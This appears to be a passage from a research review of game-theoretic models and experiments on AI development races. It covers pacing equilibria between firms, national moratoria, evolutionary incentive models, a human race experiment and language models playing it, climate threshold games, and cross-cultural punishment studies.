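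### How to measure enmity

Researchers could measure an official's enmity toward a rival by asking the official to choose between two hypothetical options. In the first, the rival is certain to win safely. In the second, the official's own country wins safely with probability *p*, and otherwise there is a disaster. The official's enmity is 1 − *p* at the value of *p* that makes the options seem equally good. Someone who would choose the second option only if *p* were above 60% has an enmity of 0.4.

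Asking separately about the prize, the rival and the disaster would show how much of that number comes from hostility. People might give answers that suit their government or company, so researchers should also ask former officials and employees, and compare the answers with records of what they did in those jobs.

Showing that hostility changes conduct is harder. Researchers would need to compare races with similar technology and similar gaps between rivals, but different levels of hostility. If trailing developers consistently cut more safety tests when they were more hostile to their rivals, that would support Armstrong and colleagues. If developers cut the same tests regardless of hostility, the number of competitors and the size of the prize would explain more of the danger.

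## Can rivals hold back without trusting each other?

Rivals may hold back for selfish reasons, because a disaster would end their own profits too. Whether that is enough depends on how they respond to each other over time, which a model with one permanent decision leaves out. In 2026, leaders of several AI companies called for pacing, or holding back AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two companies that care only about profit would pace themselves without a government making them.

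### A race against a moving safety threshold

Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research, which neither firm controls, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can't happen while the more capable firm is at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate that may rise as the firm gets further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

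A firm's profit grows at rate α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival develops at full speed. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they both develop at full speed than if neither does.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms are:

- If they are level and below the threshold, they race up to it and then advance at speed *g*, so the risk stays at zero.
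- If they are level and a little above it, they pause until safety research catches up. If they are far above it, they race.
- If one firm is behind, it races. The leader either slows down and lets it catch up or keeps racing, whichever pays better.

The leader therefore bears most of the cost of pacing, because it has to give up its lead.

### When racing or pacing is stable

To take an invented example, suppose α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, so profits grow by 0.10 a year when both firms race. Let *g* be 0.5, let the firms discount future profits at 0.15 a year, and let the hazard above the threshold be a constant *h*.

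If both firms pace from the threshold, their profits grow at 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 a year with no risk. Pacing is worth 1 / (0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times a firm's current yearly profit. If both race, profits grow at 0.10 a year but may end at any time, so racing is worth 1 / (0.15 − 0.10 + *h*), or 1 / (0.05 + *h*), times current yearly profit. Pacing is worth more to both firms when *h* exceeds 0.05.

This only compares payoffs. Two firms can both prefer an outcome and still fail to reach it, as in a prisoner's dilemma. To find out what they would do, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria in which each firm responds only to the current positions and could not gain by changing its strategy from any position. They find two cutoffs for a constant hazard:

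- Pacing is an equilibrium if *h* is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), which is 0.05 here.
- Racing is an equilibrium if *h* is at most (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.15 here.

| Yearly hazard | Both pace | Both race | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10 | 12.5 | Only racing |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4.0 | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff matches the payoff comparison because the worst a rival can do to a firm that races is race too. A firm on the threshold can therefore always guarantee itself at least the payoff from racing together. If that payoff is more than 10, either firm will abandon pacing, no matter how sure it is that the other would have continued. Even if each firm could promise to race forever after any breach, they could not sustain permanent pacing below the lower cutoff.

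The upper cutoff depends on what a leader would do against a rival that never slows down. If a leader on the threshold paces, its profits shrink at a rate of 0.05 a year while its lead lasts (0.30 × 0.5 − 0.20 = −0.05). Pacing alone is then worth 1 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 5. Racing is worth more than 5 when *h* is below 0.15, so the leader races. Above 0.15, it slows down even though it expects no cooperation.

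Expectations can therefore decide the outcome when *h* is between 0.05 and 0.15, much as in an assurance game. At 0.10, a firm should pace if it expects its rival to follow the pacing strategy, and race if it expects its rival to race regardless. Outside that range, trust makes little difference, because the firms either race even if they trust each other or hold back even if they don't.

The middle range has a width of (1 − *g*)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. With α at 0.12 and β at 0.02, profits would still grow by 0.10 when both race, but the range would run only from 0.05 to 0.06. The more each firm's progress hurts the other, the wider the range in which their choices depend on what they expect each other to do.

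Self-interest still leads the firms to take large risks. At a hazard of 0.03 a year, they race even though racing has a 26% chance of ending in disaster within ten years. Cooperation may not be safe either. When a firm gains enough from its own progress, as it does here at a hazard of 0.10, there is also an equilibrium with memory in which the firms take turns at risky development and both do better than they would by pacing. That might suit their shareholders, but it would expose everyone else to a danger that pacing would have avoided.

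### Starting late or far ahead

These results describe firms that start at the threshold, level with each other. If they have already passed it, waiting for safety research to catch up may not be worthwhile for them. At a hazard of 0.10, two level firms would pause if they were less than about 1.6 years of full-speed development above the threshold, a gap that safety research would take 3.2 years to close. If they were further above it, they would race forever, even under the pacing strategy.

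A large lead can have the same effect. At the same hazard, a leader on the threshold would let its rival catch up only if its lead were less than about 2.7 years of full-speed development. With a bigger lead, it would lose so much profit by waiting that it would rather race. This is a reason to doubt that a large American lead would give more time for safety, although a government might use a lead differently from a company that only wants profit.

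Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06, so a hazard of 0.10 moves into the range where only pacing is an equilibrium. But research that makes systems above the threshold less dangerous, without raising the threshold, makes pacing harder. If it cuts *h* from 0.06 to 0.04 while *g* stays at 0.5, firms that could have paced without risk will race at a hazard of 0.04. Stafford and colleagues found a similar danger when safety improvements made states more willing to use a technology.

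### Hidden progress

In the analysis so far, each firm sees immediately when the other speeds up, so a firm that cheats gains almost nothing before its rival responds. But real companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. The capability earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible only once it is deployed.

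A longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead in secret. In the example, pacing survives a lag of up to about 5.8 years when the hazard is 0.10, but only up to one year when it is 0.06. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the lag, and if it is above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag.

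But when progress is hidden, racing together is also an equilibrium, however high the hazard, in the looser sense that no firm would gain by changing its own plan at the start. If two equally capable firms are both racing, neither can reduce the risk by slowing down alone, because the risk depends on the more capable firm, which would then be its rival. With secrecy, even very frightened firms could therefore still need to trust each other in order to hold back.

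Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside companies could shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models. This would help only if rivals believed the evaluators and learned about a breach early enough to respond.

### Firms that care about more than profit

In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits. They note that firms that also counted losses to society would find it easier to sustain pacing and would race in fewer circumstances.

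Suppose both firms in the example count a disaster as an additional loss of ten times their yearly profit at the time. Racing is then worth (1 − 10*h*) / (0.05 + *h*), and pacing is worth more once *h* exceeds 0.025, half the earlier threshold. At a hazard of 0.03, the value of racing together falls from 12.5 to 8.75.

Concern for society can change the outcome directly, without any increase in trust, but both firms have to share it. If only one firm counted the additional loss, the other would still gain by racing at a hazard of 0.03. Executives who expected to die in the disaster would also have a reason to count more than lost profits, even if they cared about nobody else.

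### When a rival may never stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop developing a technology but can never start again. In its model, stopping also ends the danger, because the risk comes from developing the technology, not using it.

If both firms are rational and see each other's decisions immediately, then in every equilibrium they stop once the hazard outweighs what a firm gains from its own further progress. The first firm to stop knows that its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too. A permanent stop is more reassuring than a pause because nobody can threaten to resume. But few real pauses would be permanent, since a company could usually rehire its researchers and restart its computers.

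The result changes if each firm thinks the other might be reckless and never stop. In one of their numerical examples, racing has a 63% chance of causing disaster within a year, and a firm takes two years on average to learn that its rival has stopped. There are three possibilities:

- If a firm is less than about 9% confident that its rival is rational, neither firm ever stops.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may all stop at once or all race forever.
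- Above 17%, stopping first can be worthwhile. At 50% confidence, two rational firms have at most a 4.4% chance of racing forever.

These thresholds are low because the race is so dangerous. They also describe only what rational firms do. If each firm really has a 50% chance of being reckless, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them never stops, and that firm will eventually cause the disaster alone.

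A modest improvement in monitoring could destroy an agreement to stop that a large improvement would support. Suppose each firm is about 8% confident in the other. If news that one firm has stopped takes more than 2.3 years on average to reach the other, they can agree on a date and stop together. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race, because each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will follow quickly.

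Danger that continues after development stops could also weaken restraint. In that case, a firm stops only if the yearly growth in the hazard, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard, exceeds its gain from further progress. Suppose the gain is 0.30, the discount rate is 0.15 and each further year of development adds 0.08 to the hazard. At a current hazard of 0.05 the firm stops, because 0.08 / 0.20 is 0.40, which is more than the gain. At 0.15 it continues, because 0.08 / 0.30 is about 0.27, which is less. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as having nothing left to lose. It suggests that rivals should agree to hold back before they are already living with a serious risk.

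### Countries that pause out of self-interest

Governments might also prefer restraint for selfish reasons. In the May 2026 model by Roussel and colleagues, two states choose once between pausing and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses is slower but can still win, and if it does, its system is certain to be safe. The "moratorium" is therefore a safety delay rather than a decision to give up superintelligence for good.

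As before, *W* is what the winner gains over the loser and *C* is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. The model also includes the size of the leader's advantage.

Trust can decide the outcome when states are evenly matched, but not when one is clearly ahead. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, assumes that the winner takes everything and that the states are fairly sure what success requires. The leader in the right-hand column would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

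| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Evenly matched states | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call the case where only the follower races "Subversion". The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway. The follower has a 12% chance of winning if both pause, but can raise it to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. More trust would not help, because the follower already knows about the leader's pause and is taking advantage of it.

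A smaller prize for winning would make a pause easier. If the leader shared enough of the benefits to cut *W* from 1 to 0.5, the follower would pause once *C* exceeded 1.3, instead of 3.6. Greater uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also makes a pause easier, because speed is then less likely to decide who wins. If this uncertainty doubled, evenly matched states could sustain a joint pause once *C* exceeded about 0.8, instead of 1.6.

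The assumption that a pause removes all risk may make restraint look more attractive than it is. States would gain less from pausing if they did not expect safety research to succeed in the time available. We also can't tell from the model whether a pause would last, because each state chooses only once. The model leaves out other countries that might continue, and the possibility that the loser builds its own superintelligence after the race. Roussel and colleagues expect additional competitors to make a moratorium harder.

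They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as a grave danger. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatories, a declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park later that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but weaker evidence about *C*, because a government can fund a safety institute and still fear defeat more than catastrophe. Two of the seven authors also have a stake in the conclusion, since they work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

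### Strategies that spread by imitation

Companies and governments may copy whoever seems to be doing well rather than calculate this carefully. Evolutionary game theory studies such copying by following a population of players in which the strategies that earn more become more common.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, apply it to AI races. Their population contains developers that always take precautions, developers that never do, and conditional developers that begin safely and then copy their opponent's last move. Pairs of developers race for a prize. Afterwards, a developer with payoff *A* may compare itself with one whose payoff is *B*, and copies it with probability

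1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*B* − *A*)))

where *k* measures how strongly success attracts imitators. If *k* is 0.1 and the other developer earned 10 more, the probability is 73%. If it earned 10 less, the probability is 27%, so mistakes can spread too. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random, which keeps the population from getting stuck.

Suppose reckless developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but have a 60% chance of losing everything in a setback. Suppose also that the prize matters far more than income along the way. The payoffs, which give more weight to winning sooner, are then roughly as follows.

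| Developer's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reckless | 0.6 | 0.3 |

In a large population, imitation tends to favour whichever strategy earns more against an even mix of the two. Safe developers average 0.25 against that mix and reckless ones 0.45, so recklessness spreads, although developers would earn 0.5 each if all were safe and only 0.3 if all were reckless. At this speed, recklessness spreads even though developers would earn more if all were safe whenever the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%. Below 33%, recklessness also spreads, but it gives developers higher average earnings. Above 78%, caution spreads without help.

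In a short race, a reckless rival wins before conditional developers can retaliate effectively. They do better in a long race, where income along the way matters more than the final prize. Adding competitors makes the conflict worse in short races, because at least one of them is more likely to be reckless and win.

### Rewards, penalties and promises

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models how penalties and rewards can change which strategies spread. A safe developer can slow a reckless rival, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, but doing so also slows the safe developer. If the penalty is strong enough to halt the rival, developers that punish recklessness spread whenever individual and collective interests conflict, even if punishing a rival also halts the punisher.

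Safe developers can also reward one another by sharing knowledge or staff. If two safe developers each gave up 0.1 of their speed to make the other 0.6 faster, both would move at 1 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.5, as fast as the reckless ones but without their risk. In the model, rewards also don't discourage risk-taking where it would be beneficial, as penalties can.

A regulator may not know early on whether a risk is worth taking. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore models developers who can choose whether to promise to be safe. Those who promise take precautions only if their rival promises too, and face a penalty if they cheat. Those who refuse can do as they like.

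In the example with a 60% chance of a setback, two developers that promise to hold back earn 0.5 each. If either refuses, both are reckless and earn 0.3 each. A developer that promises does no worse against one that refuses and does better against another that promises, so promises can spread without much trust. If the chance of a setback is only 20%, two reckless developers earn 0.6 each and have no reason to promise. Developers could still break their promises, so somebody has to detect and punish cheating.

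These models fit everyday safety practices better than a single race to superintelligence. Imitation takes many rounds, and a catastrophe could end the process before anyone learned from it. The models also measure the collective good mainly by developers' average earnings, so a 30% chance of a setback can count as acceptable. That would be absurd if the setback were human extinction. A promise that lets others opt out would offer little protection if a developer who opted out could kill everyone.

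Newer work adds some of the missing players. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who decide when to adopt an AI system and how often to monitor it, and developers who decide whether to make it safe. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Han, Leibo and colleagues still list the interaction of companies, users and regulators as an open area of research, and call for models calibrated with experiments. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) takes a step in that direction by combining a laboratory race with an evolutionary model.

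### Finding out which region the world is in

The clearest evidence would come from how a leading developer responds to its rivals. If it slowed down while they were still racing, it would be holding back out of fear of disaster, without needing to trust them. If it slowed down only after it had good evidence that they would too, its choice would depend on what it expected them to do. If it kept racing even after they had verifiably slowed down, only a change in the risks, the rewards or the rules would stop it. Researchers would have to rule out other reasons for a slowdown, such as a shortage of chips or a new liability law.

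They could also estimate the numbers in the models. A company that expects a 25% chance of disaster from ten years of racing puts the hazard at about 0.029 a year, below the lower cutoff in the example. Its revenue after its own releases and after its rivals' releases would give rough estimates of α and β. If rivals' releases hurt it badly, the range in which expectations matter would be wide. Records of when companies first used new models internally would show how long a breach could stay hidden. Inspectors could compare that time with the longest detection lag at which pacing would still hold.

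## Do traits or race position drive unsafe choices?

Models of AI races depend on assumptions about how developers respond to their rivals. Experiments can test those assumptions on people and show whether some people take risks whatever their rivals do. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid pairs of strangers to race each other online.

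### A race for two pounds

Pairs of players acted as companies developing a technology. In each round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They then saw each other's choice and position. Each race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and every later round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

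Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned up to 2.4 points in each round, and unsafe choices always earned more than safe ones. But unsafe choices also raised a winner's chance of a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. This chance was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Losers never suffered a setback, however many unsafe choices they had made.

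The table gives a player's average earnings in points if each player stuck to one choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, each player does better by matching the rival's choice, which makes this an assurance game. To prefer safety, a player would need to be about 68% confident that the rival will choose it when the maximum risk is 60%, but only about 3% confident when it is 90%. Self-interested players who expected their rivals to stick to one choice should therefore have been far more careful at 90% than at 60%.

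At every level of risk, players could also easily exploit a rival who always chose safely. Making one unsafe choice in nine rounds would put them half a step ahead, with only a 10% chance of a setback even at the highest maximum risk.

### What predicted unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before they collected data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players made unsafe choices 56% of the time at both levels. They also expected players' taste for risk to predict their choices. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. These picks did not predict players' choices in the race.

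The researchers added the races with a 10% maximum risk later, after players had behaved differently from their model's predictions. Unsafe choices rose to 64% in these races. But 69% of the players came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the races with a 60% maximum and 43% in those with a 90% maximum, so the lower risk may not fully explain the increase. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

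After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players tended to follow a rival's unsafe choice with one of their own. Among players who had just made a safe choice, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). If such a player had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development after a rival's safe choice, the chance would be 65% after an unsafe one.

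The size of this effect depends on the analysis. In the preregistered type of model, which allows each pair its own general level of recklessness, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Allowing for differences between pairs removes some misleading similarities between partners, but it may also remove some of their real influence on each other.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safety, a player with a 50% chance of making an unsafe choice when level would have a 57% chance when one step behind and a 43% chance when one step ahead. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices (p = 0.113). But after making an unsafe choice themselves, players who were further ahead were slightly more likely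 to make another.

The reversal may occur because unsafe choices move people ahead, so the players in front include many who were inclined to take risks from the start. This can hide any calming effect of being in the lead. Fernández Domingos and Han say that none of these associations shows what caused a player's choice.

### Room for a lasting trait

Players made their first choice before seeing any of their rival's moves, so it can't have been a reaction to them. Those who began with an unsafe choice had about 1.3 times the odds of making unsafe choices later. This link weakened slightly and became statistically uncertain once the analysis included the rival's moves and the state of the race.

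A lasting trait such as competitiveness would produce this, but so could a plan that players made while reading the instructions, or a misunderstanding of the rules that they never corrected.

The experiment did not measure social dispositions, which are tendencies in how someone treats power, cooperation or coordination. Taste for risk is a different kind of trait. None of the tests measured how much players cared about their rival's earnings or enjoyed beating people. The failed prediction about taste for risk is therefore little reason to think that social dispositions don't matter in a race.

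*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) later sorted the human players into four types by how they had played. About half started aggressively and tended to respond to their rivals in kind, and 39% started cautiously. Only 6% fitted a pattern of taking risks to catch up, and another 6% mostly repeated their own choices. The sorting is rough, but it suggests that race position strongly influenced only a minority. When the same players were sorted separately, those who followed different patterns also differed in their taste for risk. This trait may therefore have influenced how people played without changing how often they took risks.

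### The four-strategy model

Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model to explain the results. It includes the three strategies from Han's earlier models of AI races (always safe, always unsafe, and starting safe and then copying the rival's last move) and adds a fourth, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival's last move. Strategies spread by imitation, as in the earlier models, and β measures how strongly higher earnings attract imitators.

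When β is 2, players almost always imitate a strategy that earns clearly more. Always choosing unsafely then dominates at a maximum risk of 10%, starting unsafe and copying dominates at 60%, and starting safe and copying dominates at 90%. Pham and colleagues reconstructed this version and got predicted unsafe-choice rates of 99%, 98% and 2%. Real players instead chose unsafely 64%, 56% and 56% of the time.

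The model fits much better with β at 0.01 and a 5% chance of switching at random. At that β, however, a player copies a strategy that earns 50 points more only 62% of the time and one that earns 50 points less 38% of the time, so earnings have little effect on which strategies players copy. People who picked among the four strategies at random would also make unsafe choices about half the time, so the better fit is weak evidence that players were following these strategies.

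The model also can't test whether falling behind matters, because none of its strategies depends on who is ahead. The researchers treat copying as a rough substitute for more complicated behaviour that does depend on who is ahead.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported on seven language models that played the same game, each against another copy of itself. The table compares six of them with people.

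| Players | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Race position |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stood out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

Similar average rates of risk-taking can result from very different behaviour. GPT-5.4-nano took risks about as often as people did, but its choices depended very little on what its rival had just done. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its choices followed the earnings table much more closely than people's did.

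People also varied more. A computer analysis found 11 common patterns of play, and the human players used all of them. Almost all the games played by Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed just two, both starting with safe choices on each side. If rival companies relied on the same model for strategic decisions, they might lose the mixture of cautious and reckless judgement found in a group of people. That could make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the model.

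The instructions given to the models affected unsafe choices much more than any trait the researchers measured in people. Pham and colleagues told some models that they represented an executive with a particular taste for risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An AI adviser's apparent disposition may therefore depend heavily on what its user tells it to be.

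It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game, because the researchers tested understanding only in a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. Most of the seven were also small, cheap versions, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest systems would do.

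The effect of position is hard to identify in races with three to five copies of GPT-5-nano. With no description of an executive, the model made unsafe choices 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With the boldest descriptions, the rates were 63% when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the pattern reversed because the copies that took the most risks had moved into the lead.

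### When everyone shares the loss

In the race experiment, a setback harmed only the winner, but a catastrophe from advanced AI could harm every competitor. Climate researchers have studied shared losses with threshold games, in which the members of a group must together contribute a set amount of money or risk losing what they kept.

In a version by Milinski and colleagues (2008), described in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, six players started with €40 each and had ten rounds to raise €120 together. If they failed, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing whatever they had kept. At 90%, a player who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20, while a player in a group that paid nothing would keep €4 on average. Yet only about half the groups facing the 90% risk reached the target. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of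 Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups that failed came close, so their players had contributed most of the money needed and still risked losing the rest of their own.

These players at least knew how much they needed to raise. Barrett and Dannenberg ran a similar game with groups of ten, in which the threshold was 150 poker chips. 80% of groups avoided the loss when players knew the threshold, but every group failed when players knew only that it was between 140 and 160. Narrowing the range to 145 to 155 raised the success rate to 40%.

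Uncertainty has this effect because it changes players' incentives. If the threshold is known and a group is one contribution short, that contribution saves everyone. But if the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, one more contribution only slightly reduces the chance of disaster, so each player is tempted to leave it to someone else. As *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains, an assurance game then turns back into a prisoner's dilemma with many players.

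Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated the comparison with 240 people at an Australian university. Players again started with 40, this time in dollars, and would lose 90% of what they had left if their group missed the threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, so each extra dollar reduced the chance of disaster by 1 in 240. That reduction was worth about 9 cents to a player who had $23 left.

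If the threshold had been $120 in every case, 90% of the groups that knew the threshold would have succeeded, compared with 30% of those that didn't. The success rate would have been 70% for groups that learned halfway through that the threshold was between $108 and $132. With only ten groups of each kind, the improvement over 30% could be due to chance. A vaguer warning, that the threshold was between $84 and $156, made little difference.

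These differences are hard to attribute to character, because the groups came from the same population. The groups that knew the threshold took part later than the rest, but their members reported similar levels of trust and altruism. The difference in information alone seems to explain why some groups succeeded and others failed.

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model know which level of capability is dangerous, but real developers don't. Even developers willing to cooperate on holding AI back might therefore fail to stop in time, each hoping that its next step is still safe. Research that locates the danger fairly precisely could help them as much as greater trust would.

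Dispositions still had some influence in threshold games. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players in culturally mixed groups could exchange messages about their mood and expectations. The messages improved results overall but did not change the behavior of players who habitually left others to contribute. Pro-social players were better at continuing to contribute when their group had fallen behind.

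### Do societies differ enough to matter?

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same cooperation game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each member of a four-person group received 20 tokens per round and could keep them or put them into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so a contributor lost 0.6 on each token while the group as a whole gained 0.6. In one version, players could also punish one another after each round by paying one token to take three from someone else.

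The table gives average contributions out of 20 in four of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The opportunity to punish widened the differences between the 16 cities. Average contributions ranged from 4.9 to 11.5 without punishment and from 5.7 to 18.0 with it. Melbourne's students contributed the least without punishment but ranked eighth with it, so a city's rank in one version of the game did not reliably predict its rank in the other.

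Punishment helped less in cities where players used it against people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment, and cities with more of it had much lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). They think revenge explains much of it, because people punished generous players more after being punished themselves. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging.

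These are correlations, and causation could run in either direction. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* points out that low cooperation might result from antisocial punishment rather than cause it.

Differences of this size could matter for an agreement on AI, because penalties that make one group cooperate might provoke retaliation in another. But the results give little reason to think that Americans and Chinese are too different to enforce an agreement. Students in Boston and Chengdu contributed similar amounts when they could not punish each other, and rarely punished cooperators when they could. Still, students from one city are a small sample of a country, and no group in the experiment mixed people from different cities.

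The structure of the game can also outweigh culture. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, ran two games in southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common. In the standard game, it harmed cooperation, as Herrmann and colleagues would expect. But in the second game, where the lowest contribution determined what the whole group received, punishment raised contributions substantially. AI safety may sometimes resemble the second game, because one careless developer could cause a disaster for everyone.

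### Seeing every gain as someone's loss

People and societies also differ in zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group's gains usually come at others' expense. An official who thought this way might see a rival's safe success with AI as a loss, which would raise enmity as race models define it.

In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) asked about 20,400 Americans between 2020 and 2023 how far they agreed with four statements, about ethnic groups, citizens and non-citizens, income classes, and countries that trade with each other. People who saw one of these relationships as zero-sum tended to see the others that way too (correlations from 0.29 to 0.57). That suggests a general outlook as well as opinions on particular subjects.

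Chinoy and colleagues traced the outlook to people's own lives and to their families' histories:

- People whose families had risen in income relative to others were less zero-sum.
- So were immigrants and, to a lesser extent, their children and grandchildren.
- Black Americans with enslaved ancestors were more zero-sum than other Black Americans.
- People were also more zero-sum if they, their parents or their grandparents grew up in counties that had more slavery in 1860.

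A separate check with data from 72 countries found less zero-sum thinking among people whose countries' economies had grown faster during their first 20 years of life. Families pass on many other things, so none of this proves that the experiences caused the outlook. But if they did, a government could do little to change it in the few years before someone might build superintelligence.

Who holds power could change much faster. In the survey, Democrats were somewhat more zero-sum than Republicans on average, but both parties contained people with very different outlooks, so a change of leader could matter more than a small difference between two countries' averages. The survey does not show whether zero-sum thinkers would take more risks in an AI race. It covered subjects such as taxes and immigration, and someone can believe that trade has losers without wanting to defeat a foreign rival.

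### From small games to a shared disaster

Several features of the race experiment make it an uncertain guide to how companies and governments would behave. The prize was £2 and the total bonus at most £5, so some players may have treated the race as entertainment and taken risks they would avoid with their own business. Others may have seen little reason to gamble for so small a prize. Players decided alone and could not talk, whereas executives and ministers have advisers, boards and treaties. But the players saw every move their rival made, which developers can't do.

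The assumption that setbacks are private is a bigger problem. In the four-strategy model, starting safe and then copying the rival succeeds at 90% partly because a player who does this against a reckless rival stays half a step behind, loses the race and so never faces a setback. Losing would not protect that player if the winner's AI killed everyone.

If a winner's setback also wiped out the loser's earnings, a safe player facing a reckless rival at a maximum risk of 90% could expect about 0.5 points instead of 5.4. To prefer safety, a player would need to be about 12% confident that the rival would also play safe, up from about 3%. At a maximum risk of 60%, the required confidence would rise only from 68% to 71%. A shared disaster can therefore make safety less attractive to self-interested players, because caution no longer protects them from a rival's recklessness.

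People who care about others might respond in the opposite way. In the original game, an unsafe choice could make a rival lose the race but could not destroy the rival's earnings. In a shared disaster, an unsafe choice could destroy those earnings too, so concern for others would become a reason to be careful. The experiment can't show how strong that reason would be.

Every race in the experiment also had two competitors and the same prize. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, and their results are consistent with that advice, but they did not test it by comparing races with more and less pressure.

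### Separating trait from position

A better experiment would change players' positions at random. Between rounds, the computer could announce a lucky breakthrough that moved one player forward by a step or two. Players who fell behind would then be no more cautious or reckless by nature than those who moved ahead. The computer could also occasionally replace a player's choice with the opposite one, which would show how much a rival's unsafe move influences a player's next choice.

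Before racing, players would divide money between themselves and a stranger, to show whether they were pro-social, individualistic or competitive. They would also estimate how likely a rival was to choose safety. Each player would then run several races against different rivals, some with a private setback and some with a shared one.

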